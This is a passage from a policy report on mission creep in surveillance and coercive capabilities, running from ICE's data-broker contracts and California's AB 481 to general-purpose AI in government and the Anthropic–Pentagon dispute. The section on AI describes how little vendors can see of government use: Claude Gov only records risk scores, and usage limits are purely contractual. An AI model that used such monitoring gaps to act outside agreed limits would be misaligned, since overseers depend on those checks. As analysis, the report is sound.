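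ICE also pays data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records, to monitor people continuously. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a $125 million contract to monitor up to one million people and flag potential crime and fraud before they happen. In an earlier request to companies, ICE sought data including court and property records, social media posts, international travel and phone or vehicle locations. It received more than 50 responses, but only one offer after it changed its requirements.

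The defense contractor CACI ran a similar service from September 2020 to March 2025, which also had to be able to track a million people. ICE committed about $106 million to it. If the list were full, that would be roughly $24 per person per year, less than the cost of having an officer watch someone for an hour. At that price, an agency has little reason to limit the list to its most serious cases.

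Critics told Wilkinson that research gives no reliable way to predict who will become a criminal. That is a strong objection to the contract's stated aim, but a weaker one to using the same service to find people ICE has already decided to arrest. The department declined to discuss its safeguards. Much of this data comes from companies, so the court orders on tax and Medicaid records don't restrict it. ICE can also afford more of it now that its annual budget has nearly tripled, to $28.7 billion in 2025 (Quintin, 2026, *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*).

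### What governments say sharing achieves

The US government argues that sharing these records is lawful and helps it find offenders and people who receive benefits they aren't entitled to. The Justice Department told an appeals court that the order on tax records was hindering criminal law enforcement (Sikes, 2026, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*). The Department of Homeland Security called the December Medicaid ruling "a victory for the rule of law and American taxpayers". The courts have accepted much of the legal argument, finding that the statutes allow some sharing of both tax and Medicaid records.

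The fraud argument is weaker. Officials say addresses help them identify people who are in the country unlawfully and might be receiving benefits, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Is ICE undermining patient privacy by using Medicaid data* (2026). But as The Washington Times notes, they can't enroll in federal Medicaid, although it can pay for their emergency care and some states fund further benefits themselves. A patient whose emergency treatment Medicaid lawfully covered has not committed fraud. Auditors could also look for fraud without giving addresses to officers who make deportation arrests. The government's argument would be much stronger with a count of the fraud cases that the shared data has uncovered.

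Singapore's ministers made a better argument because they limited it to serious crimes. Tan asked Parliament to imagine police trying to identify the rest of a terrorist cell after an attack, and few people would want to withhold contact data in that situation. But police did not use the data in any investigation in the fourteen months after Parliament passed the law.

### Whether people stay away

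Critics most often warn that people will avoid services they need. The Economic Policy Institute predicts that immigrant families, including members who are citizens, will be less likely to seek health care. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible, since a parent without legal status might well hesitate to give a hospital their address.

By the end of April 2021, nearly four months after the disclosure, 92% of people over six in Singapore had joined TraceTogether and only 1,155 had asked to leave, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021). But enrollment is a poor measure of trust, because people also used the app to get into buildings. Singh had read accounts online of users who switched off Bluetooth as soon as they were inside. They would still count as enrolled, but the app would no longer record whom they met. He didn't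 know how many people did this, or whether they were only saving their batteries.

The city-state of Berlin ended its Luca contract in March 2022, but a written question in its parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, doesn't connect that decision with the Mainz case.

The American rulings may allow a better test. Since January 2026, ICE has had access to more Medicaid data from 28 states than from the 22 that sued. If fear of data sharing keeps immigrants away from care, their visits should have fallen further in the 28 states, after allowing for earlier trends and differences in the number of immigration raids. The test would miss some of the effect, because many patients won't know which rules apply in their state, and those in the 22 states may stay away too.

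## Rules meant to hold a capability to its first purpose

Singapore's 2021 law on contact-tracing records limited what the records could be used for, police access to them and how long they could be kept. Most governments rely on one or two such limits. Some also require agencies to get permission before acquiring a capability. All these rules depend on a particular person acting at the right moment, and many have little effect if that person does nothing.

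### Approval before purchase

California's Assembly Bill 481, which took effect in 2022, covers fifteen categories of "military equipment," including drones, armored vehicles, tear gas and assault weapons. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains that the equipment need not come from the military.

The statute, reprinted in the Marina Municipal Code, requires police to have their city council adopt a written use policy at a public meeting. Sheriffs need the same from their county's board of supervisors. Police must post the draft at least 30 days before any hearing and get approval before requesting 1033 surplus, applying for a grant, accepting a donation or borrowing from another department. The law would therefore cover gifts like Skydio's drones for Chula Vista.

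One clause deals directly with drift by requiring police to return to the council before using equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". If the policy lists only sieges and floods, sending the armored truck on routine drug searches is a breach. But the police draft the policy, and if they also list "high-risk warrants", the clause won't stop those searches.

In California, the council may approve a policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. This test is demanding on paper, and it would have given a legal argument to the chairwoman in Brunswick, Maine, who objected that the sheriff already had an armored vehicle.

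Each year the police must publish a report on how they used the equipment, and the council must vote on renewal. If a type of equipment has failed the law's standards, the council must withdraw permission for it or change the policy. The law is much vaguer about penalties for officers, requiring a policy to describe any enforceable sanctions only "if applicable". In 2024 Sacramento's council was still asking its police what consequences officers could face (CapRadio, 2024).

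Many departments don't meet even the publication rules. Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *Review of AB 481 noncompliance and inaccessibility issues*, checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group critical of police militarization. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. (One footnote lists nine sheriffs, but another notes that two of them lack a 2022 report.) Chula Vista's police were among the 16. Oceanside's police had posted an inventory but no account of how they had used the equipment. Some departments may have given their councils reports that they didn't post, which the review wouldn't show.

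Reports can also leave out most of the coercion. The ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025) found that about half the sheriffs omitted some or all of their assault rifles. Some agencies count a rifle as "used" only when an officer fires it. Maryland's SWAT teams seldom fired their weapons, so that definition would miss nearly every time a team held a household at gunpoint. San Diego's police do better, with separate counts for displaying a firearm and pointing one at someone.

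Councils mostly approve what police ask for. Union City has renewed its ordinance every year since 2022, according to Tri-City Voice. Chico's council voted 4–3 to approve a list of military equipment costing more than $1.3 million, according to ChicoSol's *Chico PD gets military equipment proposal through Council*. LAist's *LAPD can continue to use military weapons, foam bullets and tear gas* reports that its journalists had seen officers fire at protesters who were running away. The Los Angeles council still voted 8–4, after the 2025 protests against immigration raids, to let police keep tear gas and foam-bullet launchers.

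Outright refusals seem to be rare. The best known is San Francisco's reversal on lethal robots. More often, the police ask for less or withdraw a request:

- Sacramento's police got approval for $95,000 of equipment in 2024, about a quarter of their request the year before, according to Davis Vanguard's *Sacramento City Council OK’s New ‘Military Equipment Policy,’ Purchase of Drones, Grenades*.
- In Eureka, a request for permission to research drones came off the agenda the day before the council meeting, DroneXL (2025) reported.
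- Richmond's council left its annual equipment report unresolved after residents objected to plans that included a $483,667 armored vehicle, according to the Grandview Independent.

These cases suggest that having to ask in public restrains some police departments, though a department may also ask for less because it already has what it wants.

Local surveillance ordinances apply the same idea to cameras, plate readers and software. In the first 18 that EFF compared, an agency typically publishes an impact statement and a proposed policy, and the council decides after public comment. A review in the legal publication Lawfare found that 13 of 14 such laws let the council or a separate body reject an acquisition.

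San Francisco's experience shows that the effect of an approval rule depends heavily on what happens when approval doesn't come. Its 2019 ordinance gave departments until the end of that year to propose policies for technology they already had. The San Francisco Office of the Controller's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that 31 of those technologies still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The city had not assigned any office to monitor compliance. People harmed by a violation can sue only after giving the city notice and 30 days to fix the problem. AB 481 is stricter because it required police to stop using existing equipment if the council had not approved it within 180 days of receiving the department's policy.

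San Francisco voters loosened the ordinance in March 2024. Police may now use new surveillance technology for up to a year before proposing a policy, and keep using it until the supervisors decide. Voters made this change openly, so it wasn't drift. But the supervisors will now often vote on tools that officers already rely on, and those tools are harder to refuse.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

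European data protection law mostly lets organizations collect data without asking a council first, but restricts what they do with it later. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires anyone who collects personal data to specify the purpose and forbids later uses incompatible with it. The organization itself judges whether a new use is compatible, considering how closely the purposes are linked and how the change could affect the people concerned.

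If it judges wrongly, a regulator can order it to stop, and people can claim compensation. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all, so a tax office or health agency may risk much less than a company.

The exceptions for law enforcement are wide. A national law can authorize an otherwise incompatible use if it is necessary and proportionate for purposes such as public security or investigating crime. Police investigations come under a separate 2016 directive, which lets authorities reuse data for another law enforcement purpose on similar conditions. A national parliament in Europe could therefore let a tax office send addresses to the police, as the US tax code sometimes does. In practice, purpose limitation often means that the legislature, rather than the agency, has to approve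 a new enforcement use. The health office in Mainz released restaurant guests' details to police without a law authorizing it.

In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same principle in a Lithuanian case. A public prosecutor had been dismissed for passing information about an investigation to a suspect and the suspect's lawyer. Some of the evidence was phone data that companies had stored and handed over to help fight serious crime. The court ruled that authorities could not reuse such data to investigate misconduct in office, even misconduct linked to corruption, because that aim was less important than the one that had justified access. The ruling rests on the EU's communications privacy law, which is stricter on this point than the General Data Protection Regulation.

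The prosecutor could object because the data became evidence in a disciplinary case, but someone whose records officers used only to decide which door to knock on might never find out.

### Britain's limits on council surveillance

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by the police, the intelligence agencies and many other public bodies, including local councils. A council's own officials could authorize staff to follow someone in secret. They usually did so on the ground of preventing or detecting crime. The Act didn't require the crime to be serious, so councils used the power against littering and dog fouling as well as fraud.

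In early 2008 the council in Poole, a town on England's south coast, had a family followed for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area, which is used in deciding who gets a place. The parents learned of this only when council officials told them. They complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about covert surveillance, and in 2010 it ruled that the council had acted unlawfully. The original rules had already forbidden this operation, but nobody outside the council had to check it beforehand.

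Parliament and ministers added two checks from 1 November 2012. A council must now get a magistrate's approval before it starts this kind of surveillance. In England and Wales, the suspected offense must also carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Dog fouling and littering, which carry only fines, no longer qualify. A false address on a school form may still qualify, because an official could describe it as fraud, which carries long sentences. In a case like Poole's, the magistrate's approval may therefore be the more important check.

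The surveillance inspectors' annual figures show that use by councils and other civilian public bodies fell after 2012, but it had already been falling. The reform probably contributed to the decline, though the embarrassment over Poole and cuts to council budgets may have mattered as much.

### Expiry and deletion

San Diego has switched off two camera systems in six years. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the immigrant rights group PANA, describes both. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors to report on traffic and parking. The Sustainability Department had proposed them. The police didn't realize for well over a year that 3,000 of the lights had cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes. After protests about privacy, the city switched off the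 whole system in the late summer of 2020.

In 2023 the council approved a smaller system of 500 streetlight cameras and Flock's license plate readers. By then the city had a surveillance ordinance under which the council reviews each technology every year. In June 2026 a majority voted to keep Flock. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a report by the local broadcaster KPBS, says news broke in November that police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and the council voted 7–0 to end the use of plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorization for the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

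All but two police administrators lost access the next day, and Flock had disconnected its services by the end of the week. On 22 November the city was still working with Flock to erase the data, but planned to keep anything police had already saved as evidence.

Singapore went further and deleted its contact-tracing data, except for the records from one murder case. An exception for evidence is reasonable, but it means that whatever officers have already copied survives the deletion. Residents of both cities also have to take the operator's word that the rest is gone.

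Both systems ended by decision rather than on a fixed date. Someone in Singapore had to decide that the pandemic was over, and San Diego's council, which had voted the other way five months earlier, acted only after a scandal. A short automatic deadline, such as Minnesota's seven-day limit on keeping drone footage that isn't part of an active investigation, takes effect without such a decision.

### How the rules compare

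| Rule | When it applies | Can an outsider see a breach? | Can one official undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before purchase | Before the police have the equipment, then yearly | A missing report, yes; an unreported use, no | Usually not, because the council must vote |
| Purpose limitation | After the data exist, before each new use | Rarely, unless the data appear in a court case | No, but a legislature can create exceptions |
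| Limits on users and offenses | After the power exists, before each operation | Rarely, because the surveillance is secret | Not the magistrate's role; a minister can propose a new seriousness threshold |
| Expiry and deletion | After the data exist | A switched-off camera, yes; a surviving copy, no | Not if it is in a statute |

Only approval before purchase can stop a department from getting a capability, so it is the best protection against the pressure to find uses for idle equipment. It protects less once the equipment has arrived, because the council that approved the purchase learns about daily use from the department's own report. A magistrate sees each request before the surveillance happens, but hears only from the council making the request.

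All four are harder to reverse than the executive orders on surplus equipment, which successive presidents revoked with a signature, or an AI company's usage policy, which the company can rewrite itself. But voting rules can also keep a capability in use. In October 2026, Los Angeles council members voted 9–6 to veto a police trial of Axon's plate readers, but the trial went ahead because a veto needed ten votes (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). San Diego's mayor chose not to veto the end of the Flock program, though the council probably had the votes to override him.

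### What strict limits cost

Strict limits can block uses that most residents would support. San Diego's first streetlight cameras recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and the footage later helped convict the deputy. A rule that confined the cameras to traffic would have kept that recording out of court. Footage that cleared a suspect would be just as hard to replace.

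Police make a similar argument about weapons. Jim McDonnell, the Los Angeles police chief, told the council that foam launchers give officers an alternative to deadly force. That is persuasive when an officer would otherwise fire a gun, but much less so when officers use the launchers on a crowd. *Divided Berkeley council upholds police tear gas ban* (Raguso, 2026) reports that Berkeley's council voted 5–4 in September 2026 to keep its ban. The council rejected tear gas even where the case for it is strongest, since the proposal would have allowed it only in certain high-risk emergencies (*Calif. City Rejects Proposal to Restore Police Use of Tear Gas*, 2026).

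These rules also create administrative work. San Francisco's auditors warned that the city may be wasting resources because its ordinance requires the same approval process for every technology, however little it affects privacy. San Jose instead sorts uses by risk and sends only the high-risk ones to its council. Berkeley's police oversight board opposed a January 2026 plan to replace the city's equipment ordinance unless the council heavily revised the plan, but agreed that the city should cut duplicate reporting (Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Item 21 on the Berkeley City Council's January 27, 2026 Agenda* (2026)).

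Narrow exceptions can deal with much of this. San Francisco lets departments use unapproved technology when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, provided they report it afterwards. A city could likewise allow access to footage of a particular killing only by court order, without giving every officer a searchable archive. It is harder to write an exception to a deletion rule, because nobody knows in advance which recording a court will need.

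## General-purpose AI in military, police and immigration agencies

An agency that buys access to a general-purpose AI model can't list in advance what it could do with the model, whereas a town council voting on an armored truck knows roughly how the police could use it. Staff can use the same model to shorten a memo, sort tips from the public or suggest whom to investigate, and they can switch between these tasks without buying anything new.

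Most of these models are large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to answer questions and write. With access to software tools, such a model can also act as an agent, carrying out many kinds of multi-step tasks, sometimes with little human direction.

### From a cheap contract to a shared platform

Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, is the best-documented case of a general-purpose AI entering government, because Anthropic sued the Trump administration in 2026 and the case put its federal work on record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how agencies adopted it. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In June 2025 it received a security authorization for sensitive but unclassified work, under a program meant to spare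 each agency from repeating the same checks. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches at a price Anthropic advertised as $1.

At that price, an office can adopt the model before deciding how to use it, just as it could with a free armored truck. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a government-wide deal through 2028.

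The early civilian uses were probably mostly office work, though the evidence is indirect. When President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the agencies that moved to cut off access included the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, NASA and the federal personnel office. Most of these agencies rarely use force. But the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration agency ICE, also told staff to block Anthropic's tools.

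Agencies can also get a model adjusted to their work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The change was sensible, since a health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but it also shows that a company may loosen a model's refusals when a government customer complains.

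The next step is a shared platform, where staff can use one or more models through a single login. The General Services Administration runs one called USAi, and the Pentagon has GenAI.mil. Once a model is on such a platform, a team may not need a new contract to use it for a new purpose. A rule that requires approval before purchase would then not apply, unless it also covers new purposes, as California's law on police equipment does.

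Police departments often get these models through a vendor they already use. Since 2024, the Taser maker Axon has sold Draft One, which uses an OpenAI model to turn body-camera audio into a first draft of a police report. This is office work, but prosecutors rely on police reports when deciding whether to charge someone, so a mistake the officer misses could have serious consequences.

### STELLA, the immigration agency's planned platform

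ICE is building a platform called STELLA (Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents). *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the platform using documents that ICE released after a public records request. It will give the agency's developers a secure place to build and test AI tools, with language models, login controls, code scanning, guardrails and logs. Developers will also be able to experiment with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers.

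ICE told the news site FedScoop that after deployment "additional use cases will be added as development teams begin to use the platform". This could be a promise to keep the public list of its AI uses up to date, which would be a good sign, but it also confirms that ICE is building the platform before deciding on all its uses.

STELLA does not appear to be in use yet. ICE expected an initial release in the summer of 2026, but the public list still showed it as pre-deployment in July. In September the agency said it was still finalizing the architecture and choosing the models. It did not give error rates, name the companies involved or say which ICE data the system would use. Some of these omissions are reasonable for now, because nobody can measure the system's error rate before its model is chosen, but they would be much harder to defend once officers were relying on it.

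ICE is an enforcement agency, so an officer who uses AI in an investigation is doing the agency's ordinary work. Drift would occur if the platform's purpose changed. In January, comments by ICE's chief information officer suggested that STELLA was part of an effort to automate business functions, and DHS lists it as an "Enterprise AI Assistant". If a team later used STELLA to rank people for arrest, a tool introduced for office work would have become coercive, possibly under the same name.

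ICE already uses or is developing AI for some similar tasks. Its more than 40 listed uses include searching mobile devices for investigations, processing tips, and finding leads in publicly available information. ICE also recently retired a résumé-screening tool and a system that assessed whether noncitizens could stay in their communities while their immigration cases proceeded. Retiring that system removed an algorithm from decisions about people's liberty, but that doesn't mean ICE detained fewer people.

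### What the DHS inventory discloses and omits

STELLA is on the public record because federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. According to Briefly's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, the DHS inventory for 2025 contains 238 uses, 86 of them for law enforcement. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* puts the 2024 total at 198, about 70 of which concerned law and justice.

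The total therefore grew by a fifth, while law enforcement's share rose only from about 35% to 36%. The comparison is rough because DHS changed its categories between the two years, but it shows no sign of a shift toward enforcement. The total is also a poor measure of coercion, as are the item counts for surplus military equipment, because a face-recognition app that officers use on the street and a program that sorts emails each count as one entry.

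The public can still learn a good deal from an entry. According to FedScoop, the inventory published in January 2026 lists Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for officers' phones, and shows that ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using it in May 2025, about eight months earlier. If agencies add new functions to STELLA, it could take as long or longer for them to appear in a yearly inventory.

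The inventory leaves out classified tools. In 2024 GAO also found that DHS did not verify whether the uses it listed were really AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not.

The rules for classifying the AI uses in the inventory matter more than the number of uses. Under the Trump administration's policy, AI used in law enforcement or biometric identification is presumed to be "high-impact", which means the agency must manage its risks more carefully. Agencies can exempt some uses from that presumption, and FedScoop found that DHS appears to do this often. Many exemptions may be justified, since software that formats an officer's paperwork doesn't need the same checks as software that identifies a suspect. But an agency that wants to use a tool has an incentive to decide that the tool's impact is low.

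DHS also missed its 3 April 2026 deadline to report how it was managing these risks and did not update the inventory until July, FedScoop reported. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards. The missed deadline and the questions ICE left unanswered about STELLA support that criticism, although reporters would have had much less to ask about without the inventory.

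### What AI companies forbid

AI companies set their own limits in usage policies, which list prohibited uses of their models. These limits have loosened. Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses outright. The company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Both companies could make these changes without a vote by anyone outside the company.

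Anthropic's policy for the military also allows more than its commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

These prohibitions rest almost entirely on trust. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, only records risk scores, and Anthropic can see neither those scores nor the Pentagon's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst broke the policy, Anthropic would probably find out only from a contractor, a whistleblower or a reporter.

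A ban on mass surveillance "of Americans" would not clearly protect an immigrant without legal status. This version of the policy also covers only the Pentagon's work, not ICE's.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's usage policy prohibits it. A company's published policy is therefore no longer a good guide to how the Pentagon may use its model.

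### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began before that order, in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* summarizes as covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

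On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The objection on weapons could disappear as models improve, but the one on surveillance would become stronger.

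According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. The offer would have made the limits more flexible, but it also gave the Pentagon its best example of a vendor placing itself inside military decisions, since a commander can't wait for a company's answer during an operation.

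Matters got worse after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic itself put these reports into the court record. Michael wrote that an executive's questions about a sensitive operation raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before it acted that the company did not object to that use.

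On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both essential and a danger to national security.

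Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

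### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking the government's measures while the case continued. The government appealed a week later. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a hearing. She set aside the designation, the ban on contractors, and other agencies' measures against Claude.

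The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product |
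| Main ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |
| Designation | Set aside | In force |
| Latest known position | Government's appeal of the March injunction open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was like a hostile saboteur, and the government's evidence for that was a four-page memorandum. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. In its view, it was enough that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do whenever it trains a new version.

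Both courts have a point about the technology. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, so the fear of a remote "kill switch" was unfounded. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". It will want newer versions, which Anthropic will train. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, which should catch an obvious refusal but might miss a subtle one. But that risk exists with every vendor, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

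Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, writing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

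For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider ban is not in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that in April the appeals court for California paused the government's appeal until the Washington case was resolved, so a final decision could take a long time.

### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day the government cut ties with Anthropic. Since Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause.

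OpenAI's deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But his company's experience suggests asking of any such safeguard whether the vendor can see how the military uses the model and whether it can do anything about a use that breaks the terms.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from some employees of the rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, along with briefs from former military leaders and the ACLU.

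### Whether a vendor should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected government should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on, commanders can't be sure the tool will work when they need it.

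This is a strong argument about legitimacy. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company can drop the limits it sets, as OpenAI and Google did. Someone who is glad that Anthropic set these particular limits might object if a vendor whose politics they disliked did the same.

The argument is weaker as a defense of the clause itself, because an agency usually decides first whether its own use is lawful, and a court may not review that decision for months, if it ever does. Judges ruled on the IRS's transfer of taxpayers' addresses only after ICE had them. Where no law addresses a new kind of surveillance, "any lawful use" permits it. Elected government also includes Congress, which could pass laws limiting AI surveillance or autonomous weapons. Such laws would bind every vendor, whatever one company's conscience allowed, and would be far more democratic than a contract clause drafted by the Pentagon.

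The Pentagon could also uphold its principle without a blacklist. Judge Lin accepted that it may choose any vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another.

### Which coercive uses are on record

The clearest evidence that a general-purpose model has supported the use of force comes from military operations abroad. According to a D.C. Circuit order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with "various military operations" in 2024. Claude's role in them is mostly unknown, and could have been anything from translating documents to helping choose targets. Fox News reported that the military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict, with humans making the final decisions, but the report doesn't name a model.

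The best-documented tool of domestic coercion is Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition tool, not a general-purpose model. General-purpose models draft police reports and sort tips, which can contribute to an arrest, but an officer still has to act on them.

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude in military operations abroad | Documented since 2024, though its tasks are mostly unknown |
| Face recognition by immigration officers | Documented since May 2025, with a specialized tool |
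| STELLA at ICE | Planned; no enforcement use reported |
| Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Feared; Judge Lin's account of the facts describes no instance |

The last row is only weak reassurance, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its model and the DHS inventory covers neither the Pentagon nor classified tools. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about a military use, the Pentagon cited the question as one of its reasons for excluding the company, which gives other vendors a reason not to ask.

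## What the earlier cases predict for AI agents

Five conditions recur across the cases of surplus equipment, emergency units, drones and shared records. None of them guarantees drift, and most cases lack at least one, but they make a reasonable checklist for AI agents.

| Condition | Earlier example | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| One more use costs little | Drone flights in Chula Vista | Yes |
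| Capacity sits idle | SWAT teams between sieges | Only partly |
| An emergency justifies the use | National Guard patrols in Washington | Sometimes, but agencies may not need one |
| Outsiders see little | Searches of license-plate cameras | Yes, above all in classified work |
| One official can lift the limits | Executive orders on surplus equipment | Yes, except for limits in statutes |

Of the causes in the earlier cases, idle capacity applies least to AI agents. A town pays for its SWAT team all year, so the commander has a reason to find it work. Many customers pay for AI models by usage, so an idle agent costs them nothing. But extra use is free under a flat-price deal, and an agency that buys its own computers to run models will want to keep them busy. Even so, agencies will probably feel less pressure to justify a large fixed cost for agents than for SWAT teams.

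Emergencies also seem to matter less than the earlier cases suggest. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems: Flock's plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender military targeting system, a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-payment system. They write that a security crisis came before most of these systems, but they name only three such crises. Moscow presented Sfera as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022, according to reports they cite, the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for protesting. American agencies mostly adopted general-purpose models to save office time, which is closer to how Sfera began than to how the Guard did.

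Outsiders have trouble seeing what the government does partly because of how it defines surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that the government doesn't count data it buys from brokers as surveillance, and the Pentagon has not revealed how much it buys. The Pentagon's technology chief has said that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, but under this definition an official could truthfully deny any mass surveillance while AI agents searched the purchased phone locations of millions of people. A later Just Security article notes that no court supervises some overseas collection, which can also pick up Americans' messages.

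A single official can still remove many of the limits. President Biden issued a memorandum on national security uses of AI in 2024, and President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026. Its replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties but leaves the details to a framework due that September.

### Why scarce staff have limited coercion

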